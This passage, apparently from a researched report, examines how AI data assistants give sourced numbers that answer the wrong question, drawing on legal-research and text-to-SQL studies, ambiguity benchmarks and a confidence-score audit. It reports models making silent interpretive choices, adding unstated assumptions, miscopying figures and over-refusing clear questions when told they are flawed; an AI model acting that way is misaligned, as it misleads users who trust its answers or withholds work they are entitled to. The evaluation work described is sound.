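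Bohnet and colleagues also compared each system's share of attributable answers with its share of answers that matched the reference list. The correlation across systems was only 0.45. In one system, 65.5% of answers were attributable and 41.1% matched, while in another 46.0% were attributable and 50.1% matched. These figures don't show that sourced answers often miss the question, because some mismatches came from gaps in the lists. For instance, "Julie Kavner" counted as a mismatch for the voice of Marge Simpson because the list had only "Julie Deborah Kavner". AutoAIS agreed closely with the human judges when it ranked whole systems, with a correlation of 0.96, but much less well on the individual answers that users see.

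### Relevant sources and better odds

The software uses the question to find sources before any check begins, which helps to exclude irrelevant ones. For the owner's question, a good search finds the table of March orders and leaves out the staff rota. But the same table can be used to answer questions about customers, purchases and dates, so a query can run on the right table and still count the wrong thing.

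Search can also return irrelevant sources because their wording resembles the question's. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked Lexis+ AI, an AI tool for legal research, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case. Magesh and colleagues think the search probably matched the name of the plaintiff, William Luther, and the word "judge", which appears nine times in the opinion.

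Passing the check should still count for something, because answers with good sources are right more often. Retrieval from legal databases also seems to have reduced false statements. The specialist legal tools made fewer than GPT-4 did without a database, though each still gave a false or falsely sourced answer to between 17% and 33% of the queries.

Suppose that out of 100 answers, 70 are right, 20 contain invented numbers and 10 give a real number for the wrong question. A perfect sourcing check removes only the 20 with invented numbers. This raises the share of right answers from 70% to 87.5%, so a user has good reason to prefer answers that pass. But the 10 answers to the wrong question also pass, and the check gives the user no way to tell them from the 70 right ones.

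### A stricter meaning of "grounded"

Magesh and colleagues define grounding so that an unsuitable source does not count. They call a response *grounded* if its key factual statements make valid references to relevant legal documents, and *misgrounded* if it misinterprets a source or cites one that does not apply. They point out that computer scientists usually use "grounded" in a weaker sense, to mean that the answer sticks to the documents the system received, whether or not those documents are relevant or accurate.

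Magesh and colleagues had a good reason for the stricter definition. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations" for its tool Lexis+ AI. If a citation only has to link to a real document, they point out, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every query would meet the standard. In one answer, Lexis+ AI cited a real decision that had not been overturned, but relied on that decision's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had since overruled. The tool therefore gave the legal standard from *Casey*, although a different one now applied.

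A pure sourcing check cannot meet the stricter definition, because that definition also depends on the question. Nobody can tell whether a case applies without knowing which jurisdiction and period the lawyer is asking about. Magesh and colleagues made such judgements by reviewing the replies to more than 200 legal queries by hand. An automatic check that is given only a sentence and a document cannot make them, even if its developer calls the result "grounded".

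Even the stricter scheme does not require a complete answer. Magesh and colleagues call a response correct if it is true and relevant, even if it only partly addresses the question. They label a response "accurate" if it is both correct and grounded. A reviewer could therefore label "There were 5 purchases in March", with its link, as accurate, because it is true, comes from the right table and tells the owner that there were at most five customers.

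## How do data systems produce a sourced number for the wrong question?

When a user words a question for a data system, the system chooses a quantity to measure, selects tables and columns, and writes a query. The database runs the query, and a model describes the result in words. A mistake at any of these stages, including the user's wording, can change what the number measures, even though the number still comes from the data.

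The shop owner's question, "How many customers bought from us in March?", has the answer 3. It can go wrong in at least six places:

| Stage | What goes wrong | Figure in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The owner types "sales" but wants to know about customers | 5 |
| Target quantity | The system takes "customers" to mean people who bought more than once | 1 |
| Tables and columns | The system reads a list of 40 newsletter subscribers instead of the orders | 40 |
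| Query | The query counts rows instead of different customers | 5 |
| Result | The query lists three customers, but the software passes only the first two to the model | 2 |
| Sentence | The model writes that 3 *new* customers bought in March | 3 |

The database reports an error only when it cannot run a query, for instance because a column does not exist. None of the faults in the table would cause an error.

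### What an organisation means by "used"

Early mistakes are hard to notice because every later step can still run without error. Venkat and Anjali describe one from a trial version of their company's system, which answered questions about a government organisation's hazardous materials. A user asked how many pounds of water the organisation used per year. Water is not hazardous, but many of the products on record contain it.

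The organisation has two sets of tables that look relevant. One supports annual reports on stored chemicals under a federal rule, and the other records what staff handed out from stock. The system used the storage tables, which have columns for the chemical and for pounds. It reported a figure for each year from 2022 to 2025, including 329,949 pounds for 2024, and added a chart. The query ran, every number in the reply matched a cell in the result, and the system chose the same tables in repeated runs.

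But the storage tables give the weight of products that list water as an ingredient. A 100-pound drum of cleaning fluid that is 60% water would count as 100 pounds, whether or not anyone used it.

On a second attempt, the system was told to use the records of issued stock. It linked two tables through columns that it assumed would match, and found nothing. It did not fall back on the storage figures, but replied that a broken link between the tables was more likely than the organisation having used no water.

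An expert at the organisation then supplied the definition. "Usage" there means the weight of the chemical itself in the products that staff handed out. Each product's safety data sheet gives the percentage of water, so the calculation is:

water used, in pounds = Σ (kilograms issued × 2.20462 × percentage of water / 100)

Multiplying the kilograms by 2.20462 gave 2,618.94 pounds for fiscal 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024). The difference between that figure and the earlier 329,949 does not measure the size of the mistake, because the two cover different twelve-month periods and nobody has independently checked either. The answer changed because of the definition, since Venkat and Anjali did not alter the model or the program around it.

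People also get wrong answers when definitions are missing. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,066 business questions collected from company records, 96% of which depend on knowledge found in neither the question nor the schema, such as a firm's rules for its fiscal year. Human experts given only the question and the schema matched the reference result on 33.5% of a 212-question sample, and on 84.0% when they also had short notes on the relevant business rules. With the same notes, the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, improved only from 6.1% to 20.3%. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the agent's scores may be out of date. The experts' scores should stay relevant longer, because they reflect how little the wording and column names reveal about the target quantity.

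### Columns that no longer mean what they say

The illustrative case of the 213 sites starts from a clear question, about how many sites in one state hold a chemical. The fault lies in the location column, which the organisation no longer fills in. If the state were Ohio, and with invented column names, the two possible conditions would look like this:

| Condition in the query | Meaning | Sites counted |
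|---|---|---|
| state = 'OH' | The location column says Ohio | 2 |
| site_id LIKE 'OH%' | The site's identifier begins with OH | 213 |

Most analysts new to the organisation would write the first condition. The schema lists the location column like any other and doesn't show that it has fallen out of use. A count of its empty cells would have given a strong hint, but the user's question gives no reason to make one. Following the citation would not help much either, because the user would find two sites in Ohio that do hold the chemical and no sign of the other 211.

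Definitions can also differ between tables that look alike. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the data of Statistics Netherlands. "Green energy" can include biomass fuel in one table and exclude it in another. A municipality can have its own entry one year and be part of a larger municipality the next. Someone who asks how much a town has grown may therefore get two correctly copied figures for two different areas.

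Even the individual values in a database may have been filled in rather than recorded. Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026), in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, tested question-answering software on a database of 8.6 million crime reports from Chicago. When preparing the data, they replaced missing crime categories with "OTHER OFFENSE" and missing dates with the most common date in the same year. A count of crimes on that date can therefore include incidents that nobody recorded as happening then. Their benchmark would mark the count as correct, because the reference queries run on the same altered data.

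### Wrong period, population or denominator

With the right tables, a query can still select the wrong rows or divide by the wrong total.

*PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a query that covered the wrong period. The system looks at sample data before it writes a query, then checks the query against simple rules. In the example, the question was which three product categories had the highest percentage of California orders "shipped late in 2023". The sample data showed that the database stores California as "CA" and that a late order is one shipped after its required date. But the first query left out 2023, so it covered every year in the table. A rule caught the error because 2023 appeared in the question but not in the query.

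The repaired query passed all the rules, but it selects orders *placed* in 2023, while the question's wording more naturally means orders *shipped* in 2023. The repaired query would count an order placed in December 2023 and shipped late in January 2024. The rule requires only that "2023" appear somewhere, so a query can pass whichever date column it uses.

A data system can select the wrong population when a place name is ambiguous. Mitra, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *GRIPS*, describe a question about high schools in Monterey where more than 800 pupils qualified for free or reduced-price meals. Monterey is both a city in California and the county around it. The system selected schools in the city, while the reference answer covers the county. The question arguably allows both readings, but the two answers describe different sets of schools.

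The logic of a query can also change which records it counts. *From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026), a study of questions about road crash records, found queries that used suitable fields but grouped AND and OR conditions wrongly. Suppose someone wants crashes in rain or snow that involved a truck. If the query says "rain OR snow AND truck", SQL applies the AND first, so the result includes every crash in the rain, with or without a truck.

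In the same study, some users wanted rates adjusted for population, but the crash table has no population figures, so it can supply only shares of crashes. For a town with 10,000 residents and 100 crashes, 10 of which involved motorcycles, the table would show that motorcycles were in 10% of crashes, but not that there was one motorcycle crash per 1,000 residents. If someone asked about the risk per resident and a system answered 10%, the number would have a source, but it would be divided by crashes instead of residents.

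A denominator can also change when a query doesn't visibly divide by a different column. Databases combine tables with joins, and some joins drop records that have no match. *AskWise* (2026), which tests a system that asks users to clarify their questions, includes a query about students and their friends. One type of join kept all 16 students, including two with no friendship record. A join that required a match would have kept only 14. If there were 28 friendships, the average per student would be 1.75 with the first join and 2 with the second.

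### From the result to the sentence

A query with a faulty condition often returns zero, which looks like a valid answer. A search for customers in "California" finds none if the column stores the state as "CA". Mitra and colleagues report a query meant to count the medals the athlete Ilya Shymanovich had won at certain championships before 2019. It handled the time condition wrongly and returned 0 instead of 4. The crash study also reports that an empty or zero result is hard to tell from a real absence of crashes.

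The Chicago study shows that a query running without error is weak evidence that it answers the question. Rao and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, on 96 questions. They built a simple agent and a fuller one, and ran each five times with each of four sets of instructions. The fuller agent had the database plan each query before running it. If the database returned an error, the agent sent the message back to the model for another try. This repaired all 160 queries that failed at first, so every query the agent produced ran.

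Even so, the agent got wrong results on an average of 4.0 to 6.4 questions per run, depending on the instructions. That was roughly 5% to 7% of the 88 questions it attempted in each run, after a crude relevance filter rejected the other eight. One question asked how many districts had reported a crime in each year, but the query returned a single overall figure. Another asked about districts with no homicide offences. The query returned 23 districts, while the reference answer had 4. The database's table of district names has only 23 entries, so the result seems to mean that no district in Chicago had a homicide.

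These counts depend partly on another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which classified results that did not exactly match the reference as equivalent or not. No person reviewed its classifications.

The agents also made mistakes after the query had run. The component that wrote the final answer received only the first ten rows of a result, although some reference results had as many as 77. An answer listing the community areas above some threshold could therefore leave out most of them, even if every figure it quoted was correct.

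Copying the query result into the answer was a bigger problem. Rao and colleagues looked at 849 answers for which the query had returned a single whole number of at least 1,000. Only 399, or 47%, repeated the number exactly. In one case, the query returned 2,158,897 arrests and the answer gave 2,158,806.

The 47% averages two periods with very different results. In the earlier runs, about 20% of the answers copied the number correctly, and in the later runs all 289 did. The code had not changed. Rao and colleagues suspect that the company hosting the model changed something, but they could not confirm it. The newer systems in the study of financial filings miscopied far fewer numbers, so the 47% is not a rate to expect from current products.

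The earlier runs are still a strong argument for number checks. Most people who asked for one large figure during those runs would have received a wrong one. A short program that compared the digits would have caught every case, although it would not have flagged the 23 districts.

### How common are these errors?

Two studies sorted failed queries by cause. Tian and Zhang divided the task into understanding the question and the data, and then writing the SQL. Mitra and colleagues identified whether each query first went wrong in linking the question to the data, in choosing an operation, or in producing anything usable. Both studies used BIRD, a standard set of questions about real databases, and Mitra's team also used TempTabQA-C, a set of questions about athletes' records.

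| Study and test | Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and Zhang, BIRD | Misread the database, such as how it stores a value | 41.3% |
| | Misread the question | 24.8% |
| | Understood both but wrote the wrong SQL | 33.9% |
| Mitra and colleagues, BIRD | Linked the question to the wrong column, value, filter or table | 64.7% |
| | Found the right data but used the wrong operation or time condition | 32.0% |
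| | Produced no usable query or answer | 3.3% |
| Mitra and colleagues, TempTabQA-C | Linked the question to the wrong data | 53.9% |
| | Used the wrong operation or time condition | 43.2% |
| | Produced no usable query or answer | 2.9% |

In the audit by Mitra and colleagues, almost all the failures were wrong answers rather than broken queries. The percentages are shares of failures, and they come from models well behind today's best. Tian and Zhang pooled failures from six models, the strongest being GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, and used GPT-4o to assign the causes. Its label was correct in 88 of the 100 cases checked by hand. Mitra and colleagues do not name the model whose failures they audited, though their other experiments use GPT-5-nano and Llama 3.3 70B.

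Tian and Zhang also found that their method reduced misreadings of the database by 42%, but misreadings of the question by only 6%. A system can learn from sample data that California is stored as "CA", but it cannot learn from that data what the user meant.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *ESQ-Bench*, propose a measure called silent divergence, which sounds as if it should count exactly these failures. In fact it applies only to queries whose result *matches* the reference. Such a query diverges silently if at least one of two things is true:

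- its result also matches that of a plausible wrong query, which the researchers wrote in advance
- it breaks a stated requirement of the question when it runs on a second database, built to expose the fault

A query can return the right number by luck. Suppose the shop owner asks on 2 April how many customers bought in March, and the query covers the last 30 days. It misses customer A's order of 2 March, but A bought again later in the month, so the answer is still 3. If A had bought only on 2 March, the same query would have returned 2.

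Mishra and colleagues report that, across three levels of difficulty, between 91.5% and 99.1% of GPT-4o's matching queries counted as silent divergences. These figures come from an automated version of the measure, which mostly flags queries whose text differs from the reference query, so they are not error rates. Two competent programmers will often write different queries for the same quantity. In one of the paper's examples, two queries sum the same column, but only one first replaces empty cells with zero. SQL skips empty cells when it adds up a column, so the two totals are equal unless every cell is empty. When Mishra and colleagues applied a formal test to four questions designed to provoke the problem, they found no divergence.

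Their plain count of failures is more useful. GPT-4o failed on 243 of 550 questions about invented but realistic business databases. In 170 of those cases, its query ran but returned the wrong rows, and the database rejected the query in only 43. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they tested in June 2026, did better. About 476 of its queries ran, and 357 of those matched the reference, so a quarter of the queries that ran returned a different result.

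Newer models show a similar pattern. In the *AskWise* tests, 177 of GPT Sol's queries ran but matched neither of two reference results, and only six failed to run. In the test by Lageweg and colleagues, GPT 6 scored best on the English questions, but its results matched the reference only about 10% of the time. That test is unusually hard because the system must first find the right tables among more than a thousand. The scoring is also strict, and GPT 6 scored 0.62 out of 1 on a measure that gives credit for partly correct queries.

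A system's answer can differ from the reference and still be right. In *AskWise*, some mismatched queries had only returned the right columns in a different order. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) used an AI to label 742 distinct disagreements between a system's query and the reference. The system had answered the question wrongly in only 38.8% of them, and its most common mistake was a wrong filter. In 28.7%, the reference query itself looked faulty. In another 24.8%, the question was ambiguous on the point where the two queries differed, and both were faithful to it.

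## What if the question can be read in more than one way?

If a question can be read in two ways, an answer to either reading is responsive. Someone who marks an answer right or wrong has to choose a reading first, and the mark does not show that there was a choice.

### Two averages of the same prices

*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) gives the example of a request for the average rental price per day of some films. Suppose one film rents for $6 for two days and another for $6 for six days. The request could mean the average of the films' daily prices, $3 and $1, which is $2.00. It could also mean the average price, $6, divided by the average rental length, four days, which is $1.50.

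For *n* films, where film *i* costs pᵢ for dᵢ days, the two formulas are:

A = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ / dᵢ)

B = Σ pᵢ / Σ dᵢ

B is also an average of the daily prices, so "average rental price per day" fits both A and B. But B weights each film by the length of its rental, so the $1 film counts three times as much as the $3 film. A customer comparing price labels would probably want A, while a shop that rents out every film equally often and wants to know its income per rented day would want B.

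Xu and colleagues ran both queries on a sample database that groups films by age rating. These are three of the results:

| Film rating | Interpretation A | Interpretation B |
|---|---|---|
| G | $0.668 | $0.597 |
| PG | $0.642 | $0.600 |
| R | $0.662 | $0.616 |

The differences are a few cents, but they make G the most expensive of these three ratings under A and the cheapest under B.

Four models received the request: Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Sol and the smaller Luna from OpenAI. All four computed A. Sonnet's and Luna's answers included a note that the request left a choice open, but only Sonnet's also included a query for B. Haiku and Sol each made what Xu and colleagues call a *silent choice*, which means they used one interpretation without telling the user. All four answers would pass checks of their numbers and citations.

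### The public debt study

Economists can make the same kind of choice, with larger consequences. In 2010, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year since the Second World War. Politicians used the study to argue for cutting government debt. It was the only evidence on debt and growth in a budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed in 2013.

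Herndon, Ash and Pollin obtained the spreadsheet and, in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013), calculated average growth of 2.2% instead. Part of the difference arose because Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country's growth over its high-debt years and then averaged the countries. The United Kingdom had 19 such years, with average growth of 2.4%. New Zealand had only one year in their calculation, with growth of −7.6%, and it counted as much as all 19 British years. Reinhart and Rogoff did not justify this weighting in either version of their paper.

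Reinhart and Rogoff had also left out some years of data, and a spreadsheet error dropped whole countries. The recalculation by Herndon and colleagues separates these problems from the choice of average:

| Data used | Every year counts equally | Every country counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| With the missing years and the spreadsheet error | 1.7% | 0.0% |

A small copying error accounts for the last step from 0.0% to −0.1%.

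With complete data, the choice of average changes the result by only 0.3 percentage points. With the faulty data, the difference is 1.7 points, because the omissions left New Zealand with a single, very bad year that carried a seventh of the total weight. The published figure therefore came from the omissions as well as the averaging, though short accounts of the case can give the impression that the averaging alone was to blame.

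Giving every year equal weight is not obviously correct either. Herndon and colleagues call the country weighting inappropriate, but they concede that growth in one year may be related to growth in the next, so 19 years in one country might not deserve 19 times the weight of one year elsewhere. Readers of the 2010 paper needed to know which average it used, and preferably what the other one would have shown.

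### Three requests that differ in one phrase

If a model returns only interpretation A, it may be unable to compute B, or it may simply have left B out. Xu and colleagues built a test called SpecBridge to distinguish these cases. Each test is a set of three requests that differ only in the phrase that settles the choice. For the films, the phrases are:

| Request | Phrase | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
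| Specific, for A | "the average of each film's daily price" | A |
| Specific, for B | "average price divided by average duration" | B |
| Open | "average rental price per day" | A or B, ideally both, with the choice named |

The model gets the same instructions each time, which are to state any important assumption that the request does not settle and to write SQL for any other interpretation the request supports. Software runs the queries and compares their results with the correct ones, while a judge model checks whether the explanation states the choice.

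The design separates three failures. If a model gets a specific request wrong, it has failed to compute. If it computes an interpretation when asked for it alone but omits it from its answer to the open request, it has failed to report. If it raises the choice between interpretations in reply to a specific request, it has given a false alarm, because the wording already specifies which one is meant.

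To find realistic choices, Xu and colleagues looked at questions that models had failed in BIRD and in Spider, another standard text-to-SQL benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 then wrote sets of requests involving similar choices on 12 databases. Software and two models checked the sets, and 307 passed. Two of the researchers reviewed these without seeing how the tested models had answered, and kept 232 in which a reasonable analyst could mean either interpretation. The researchers then kept only the kinds of choice on which the benchmarks' own reference queries differ, which left 204 sets. Most were about which level to average at, what to count, whether a cutoff includes its own value, and how to treat missing values or ties.

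The models answered 80–98% of the specific requests correctly. On the open requests, they returned both interpretations much less often, even in the sets where they could compute both:

| Model | Returned both interpretations, where it could compute both |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15% |

In the sets where a model missed an interpretation, it computed that interpretation correctly on request in 72–94% of cases. The database, the instructions and the rest of the request were unchanged, so the model evidently could write the missing query. Xu and colleagues therefore call most of the misses failures to report. A model that writes better SQL would not necessarily fix them.

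The label covers two different cases, though. A specific request for B tells the model that B exists, so a model that stays silent on the open request may have considered B and left it out, or may never have thought of it. When a model named the choice and could compute both interpretations, it still returned just one of them in 10–65% of sets, so in those cases it had clearly noticed the choice. When the model was silent, nobody can tell whether it noticed, and the user gets one number and no warning either way.

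How to handle ties was the easiest choice to miss. If two products share the highest sales, a query that ends in LIMIT 1 returns only one of them, and nothing in the request gives a reason to check for ties. Sonnet returned both interpretations in only one of 22 tie sets, compared with 68% of the sets about averaging levels. Running a model repeatedly helped little. In a random sample of 55 sets, five attempts with prompts that asked only for SQL produced both interpretations in at most 14 sets, so agreement between attempts is weak evidence that a question has only one interpretation.

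Every open request in the test leaves a choice open by design, so these percentages do not measure how often silent choices occur in ordinary use. But the instructions explicitly asked for alternatives, and an assistant without them would probably offer alternatives less often.

### Ambiguity in the words

The SpecBridge requests are open about the calculation. An earlier benchmark, by Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, tests ambiguity in the wording. It counts a question as ambiguous if at least two queries with different results fit it, given the contents of the database. It covers three kinds of ambiguity:

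- *Scope*: "What activities does each gym offer?" can mean a separate list for each gym, or the activities that all the gyms have in common.
- *Attachment*: in "writers and editors who have work-for-hire contracts", the condition can apply to both groups or only to the editors.
- *Vagueness*: "banking institution" can mean a bank, a branch or both.

The best model in 2024, Llama 3 70B, found every interpretation for only 1.9% of the ambiguous questions. In some questions, a condition could apply to one group or to both. When the model got at least one interpretation of these right, it applied the condition to both groups more than 97% of the time.

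Xu and colleagues gave 120 of these questions to each of their four newer models. Even when a model answered every unambiguous version correctly, it returned all the interpretations of the ambiguous question only 12–28% of the time. But the models could compute only 49–66% of the interpretations they missed, a smaller share than on SpecBridge, so between a third and a half of the misses on AMBROSIA were failures to compute. A stronger model should help with those.

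### Why benchmarks do not show the problem

Most text-to-SQL benchmarks have one reference answer per question, even when the question allows two. One question in the BIRD benchmark is how many accounts in North Bohemia had made a transaction involving a particular bank. The reference query counts an account once for every matching transaction and returns 2,260. Counting each account only once gives 55, which BIRD marks wrong.

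Xu and colleagues found 664 questions in BIRD's development set that left a choice open and for which they could write a valid query using the other interpretation. The other interpretation changed the answer to 156 of them, about one in ten of all the questions in that set. They then gave a group of such questions to the four models and confirmed that both interpretations were valid for 79 of the questions. Under BIRD's scoring, 25% of the models' answers to these 79 questions counted as correct. When Xu and colleagues accepted either interpretation, 57% of the same answers did.

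Not all of that increase reflects real ambiguity. Xu and colleagues treat a counting question as ambiguous unless it contains a word such as "distinct". That is generous, because most people who ask how many accounts there are want each one counted once. On that reading, the reference for North Bohemia looks like the same kind of mistake as the five March "customers". For a question about how many banned cards in a card game have a white border, the reference returns 258 rows, which represent only 89 cards. On the questions about ties and counting, the models' answers matched the alternative 90 times and the reference 37 times. Some of the rise from 25% to 57% may therefore come from correcting bad references, although BIRD had penalised a good answer in those cases too.

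The benchmarks share no convention for questions where several rows tie for first place. The references in BIRD and those written for Spider return one row in over 90% of open questions. But Spider also includes questions from two older collections, whose references return one row in only 21 of 247 cases. A model that always returns one row would score well on the first group and badly on the second. Neither BIRD nor Spider gives credit for telling the user about the tie.

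### State the interpretation, or ask?

A company can settle some choices in advance by fixing its definitions, though these seldom cover matters such as ties. For the remaining choices, the easiest remedy is for the assistant to state its interpretation. Snowflake's Cortex Analyst, a commercial text-to-SQL assistant, does this with the words "We interpreted your question as". When the models in the SpecBridge test stated an interpretation, it matched their SQL in 99–100% of responses. However, someone who reads "the average of each film's daily price" still has to realise that there is another average and ask for it.

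An assistant can also ask which interpretation the user means. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst REST API* says a reply can include suggestions as well as text and SQL. If the assistant classifies a question as ambiguous, it suggests alternative questions and the user has to rephrase. According to Snowflake, its newer Cortex Agents ask clarifying questions during the conversation. Databricks' Genie asks for clarification if the people who set it up have told it to, and Microsoft's Fabric data agent also relies on instructions from the people who create it.

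A clarifying question can settle what the user means if the user understands the options. But it delays every answer by a turn, including answers that would have been the same under both interpretations. If no customer had bought twice in March, there would have been no point in asking the shop owner whether to count customers or purchases.

### Answering each interpretation separately

Xu and colleagues propose a third remedy, Decide-Then-Answer, which computes the alternatives before involving the user:

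1. The model lists the interpretations of the request, writing out each one as a full request.
2. If there is only one, a second call to the model answers it. If there are several, a separate call answers each, up to a maximum of four.
3. The software runs all the queries, drops any that fail and shows identical results only once.
4. The user sees the first answer, with the others as alternatives.

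For the films, the reply would give the result for A, explain that the request doesn't say how to average, and add the result for B. If the two results were the same, the reply would give only one number.

Xu and colleagues report that, compared with giving a single answer, the method raised the share of requests for which every interpretation was returned by 63 percentage points on open SpecBridge requests and by 29 points on ambiguous AMBROSIA questions. That comparison favors the method, since a single query cannot cover two conflicting results. Comparing the method with one call that asks the model for all the interpretations is more informative. In the table, precision is the share of returned queries that were correct when the request was clear.

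| Model and method | AMBROSIA: all interpretations (of 90) | AMBROSIA: precision | SpecBridge: both interpretations (of 111) | SpecBridge: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, one call | 26 | 49.1% | 64 | 94.6% |
| Sonnet, Decide-Then-Answer | 32 | 62.6% | 78 | 96.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol, one call | 18 | 61.4% | 47 | 83.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Decide-Then-Answer | 37 | 66.7% | 62 | 93.7% |

Measured this way, the gain is about 13 or 14 points on each benchmark, and the method makes roughly two and a half to three calls per request instead of one. Precision also improves. But on AMBROSIA the method still misses at least one interpretation in most of the ambiguous questions. An older method that lists interpretations without first deciding whether the request is open covered 54 of the 90 with GPT-6 Sol, but its precision was only 43.7%. A system that searches more for alternative interpretations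 finds more of the real ones, but it also adds unnecessary ones to more of its replies to clear questions.

Xu and colleagues also compared Decide-Then-Answer with a system that asks clarifying questions. Their simulated user had one interpretation in mind and stated it in a second message if the first reply did not show it. When one in five AMBROSIA questions was ambiguous, Decide-Then-Answer saved 35 user messages per 100 requests. At most 20 of those savings could come from ambiguous questions, so at least 15 came from clear questions that the other system had needlessly asked about. Conversations also ended with the right answer 9 percentage points more often. However, the simulated user always recognises the right alternative, whereas real people may read the first number and stop. Xu and colleagues have not yet tested how analysts respond.

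An assistant can ask a good clarifying question and still answer a different question after the user has chosen an interpretation. Many systems rewrite the conversation as a self-contained request once the user has chosen. When Xu and colleagues tried this, the rewritten request usually kept the user's choice but often lost something else, such as a formula or an output column. Keeping the original request and adding one clause, such as "Divide the average price by the average duration", gave the correct result for 80.7% of 363 interpretations. Two common rewriting methods scored 8.5 and 10.5 points lower.

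Developers can also train models to report alternatives. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to list interpretations, each with its own answer. For an ambiguous question, the training reward was the share of the known correct answers that the model found, so finding one of two would score 1/2. For a clear question, the reward was the share of the model's answers that were correct, so adding two needless alternatives to the right answer would score 1/3.

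The trained model covered every interpretation for 74.1% of AMBROSIA's ambiguous test questions. The best untrained model in that study, which was far larger, did so for 18.3%. Part of the advantage came from training on AMBROSIA's own training questions. On another benchmark, which the model had not trained on, its lead was smaller, at 49.1% to 38.2%.

Even after the researchers trained the model to answer conversational questions about a text, only 40.7% of its answers to clear questions were correct, because it often added needless alternative interpretations. People who compared its stated interpretations with its SQL judged that they matched about 92% of the time. In the remaining cases, the user would read one interpretation but get a result computed from another.

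### Questions with a faulty premise

Some questions can't be answered from the data under any interpretation, and others give too little information to choose one. In *PremiseSQL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) altered 1,800 benchmark questions so that each had a flaw, such as ambiguity, contradictory conditions, missing information or a request for facts that the database does not hold. In one example, the user asks about the "person with id 5", but the database doesn't make clear which kind of person that is. A model may assume it means an actor and return that actor's record without stating the assumption.

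Lin and colleagues gave 16 models the flawed questions and the 1,800 originals, with three kinds of instruction. These are the averages:

| Instruction | Flaws detected | Original questions for which the model wrote SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Write SQL | 31.9% | 98.8% |
| The question may contain errors, so assess it first | 67.2% | 90.3% |
| The question contains a flaw | 93.1% | 52.3% |

The last instruction was false for the original questions, but many models acted as if it were true. Under this instruction, the largest Qwen3.5 model detected 96.8% of the flaws but wrote SQL for only 0.4% of the originals, so it was hardly distinguishing flawed questions from the originals. Under the plain instruction, the best detector, Claude Opus 5.5, still missed slightly more than half of the flaws.

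With the milder warning, the models detected 97.2% of the contradictions within a question, but only 24.2% of the ambiguities and 19.3% of the cases where the user's intent was unclear. A contradiction is visible in the words, but a model can answer an ambiguous question by making an assumption. In nearly three-quarters of the failures that Lin and colleagues analysed, the model had added an unsupported assumption. Telling an assistant to be careful therefore does not reliably make it ask about ambiguous questions.

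Lin and colleagues want models to withhold SQL from every flawed question. That makes sense for a contradictory question, which no number can answer. It seems too strict for a question with two good interpretations, since the model could give the user both answers. The original questions are also less clear than the test assumes, because they come from BIRD and Spider. Objecting to the North Bohemia question would have been reasonable, but this test would have counted it as an error.

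## How many wrong answers do checks after the fact catch?

Many systems check an answer after the model has written it and withhold it if it looks unreliable. Two audits from 2026, one of answers from databases and one of answers from company filings, each found that about half of the wrong answers got past such checks.

### A score with a gate

Venkat and Anjali audited a confidence score that their own company, Numberz.ai, attaches to answers about databases. Software and a judge model grade each finished answer on several points, and a weighted average of the grades gives a score between 0 and 1:

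| Part of the score | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The tables exist, the joins link columns that match, and no placeholder codes such as −1 count as real values | 0.30 |
| Numbers | Each figure in the answer matches the query result | 0.20 |
| Safety | The lower of two grades, one for unsupported claims and one for agreement among five answers | 0.20 |
| Completeness | The answer covers every part of the question, according to the judge model | 0.10 |

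(A fifth part, for document search, did not apply to the test.) A gate then shows answers that score at least 0.80, adds a warning to those between 0.60 and 0.80, and withholds the rest. Some faults are serious enough to cap the score at 0.59 regardless of the average, so the gate withholds the answer.

A figure that matches nothing in the query result is one of these faults. Suppose the answer contains a number *x* with *d* digits after the decimal point. The number check looks for a value *c* such that:

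|x − c| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

A figure of 5.7 matches anything from 5.65 to 5.75. The check compares each figure with every value in the result, every value multiplied by 100 (so 0.833 supports "83%"), and the number of rows. It skips whole numbers from 1 to 5 and any number that appears in the question.

Unlike Proof-Carrying Numbers, this check doesn't require the model to name the record a figure came from, so it accepts any matching value in the result. It would not look for the 5 in the shop's reply at all, because the number is so small.

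For the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set five times each. The first answer was the one the system would show, and the other four served only to measure agreement. Another model, GPT-5.4, compared each first answer with the reference and labelled it right or wrong. This produced usable labels for 1,515 answers, 410 of them wrong.

### Planted errors and real ones

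Venkat and Anjali first tested the checks on errors they had planted themselves. They took answers that GPT-5.4 had labelled right and put one kind of error into 60 of them at a time. If the error was in the query, they ran the altered query and had the model rewrite its answer, so that the text matched the faulty result. These are five of the eight kinds:

| Planted error | Withheld with the error | Withheld before the error |
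|---|---|---|
| A figure that is not in the result | 100% | 40.0% |
| A date shifted by one year | 90.0% | 41.7% |
| A wrong calculation, such as a sum for an average | 75.0% | 38.3% |
| A reversed intent, such as the lowest for the highest | 75.0% | 33.3% |
| A partial answer | 70.0% | 33.3% |

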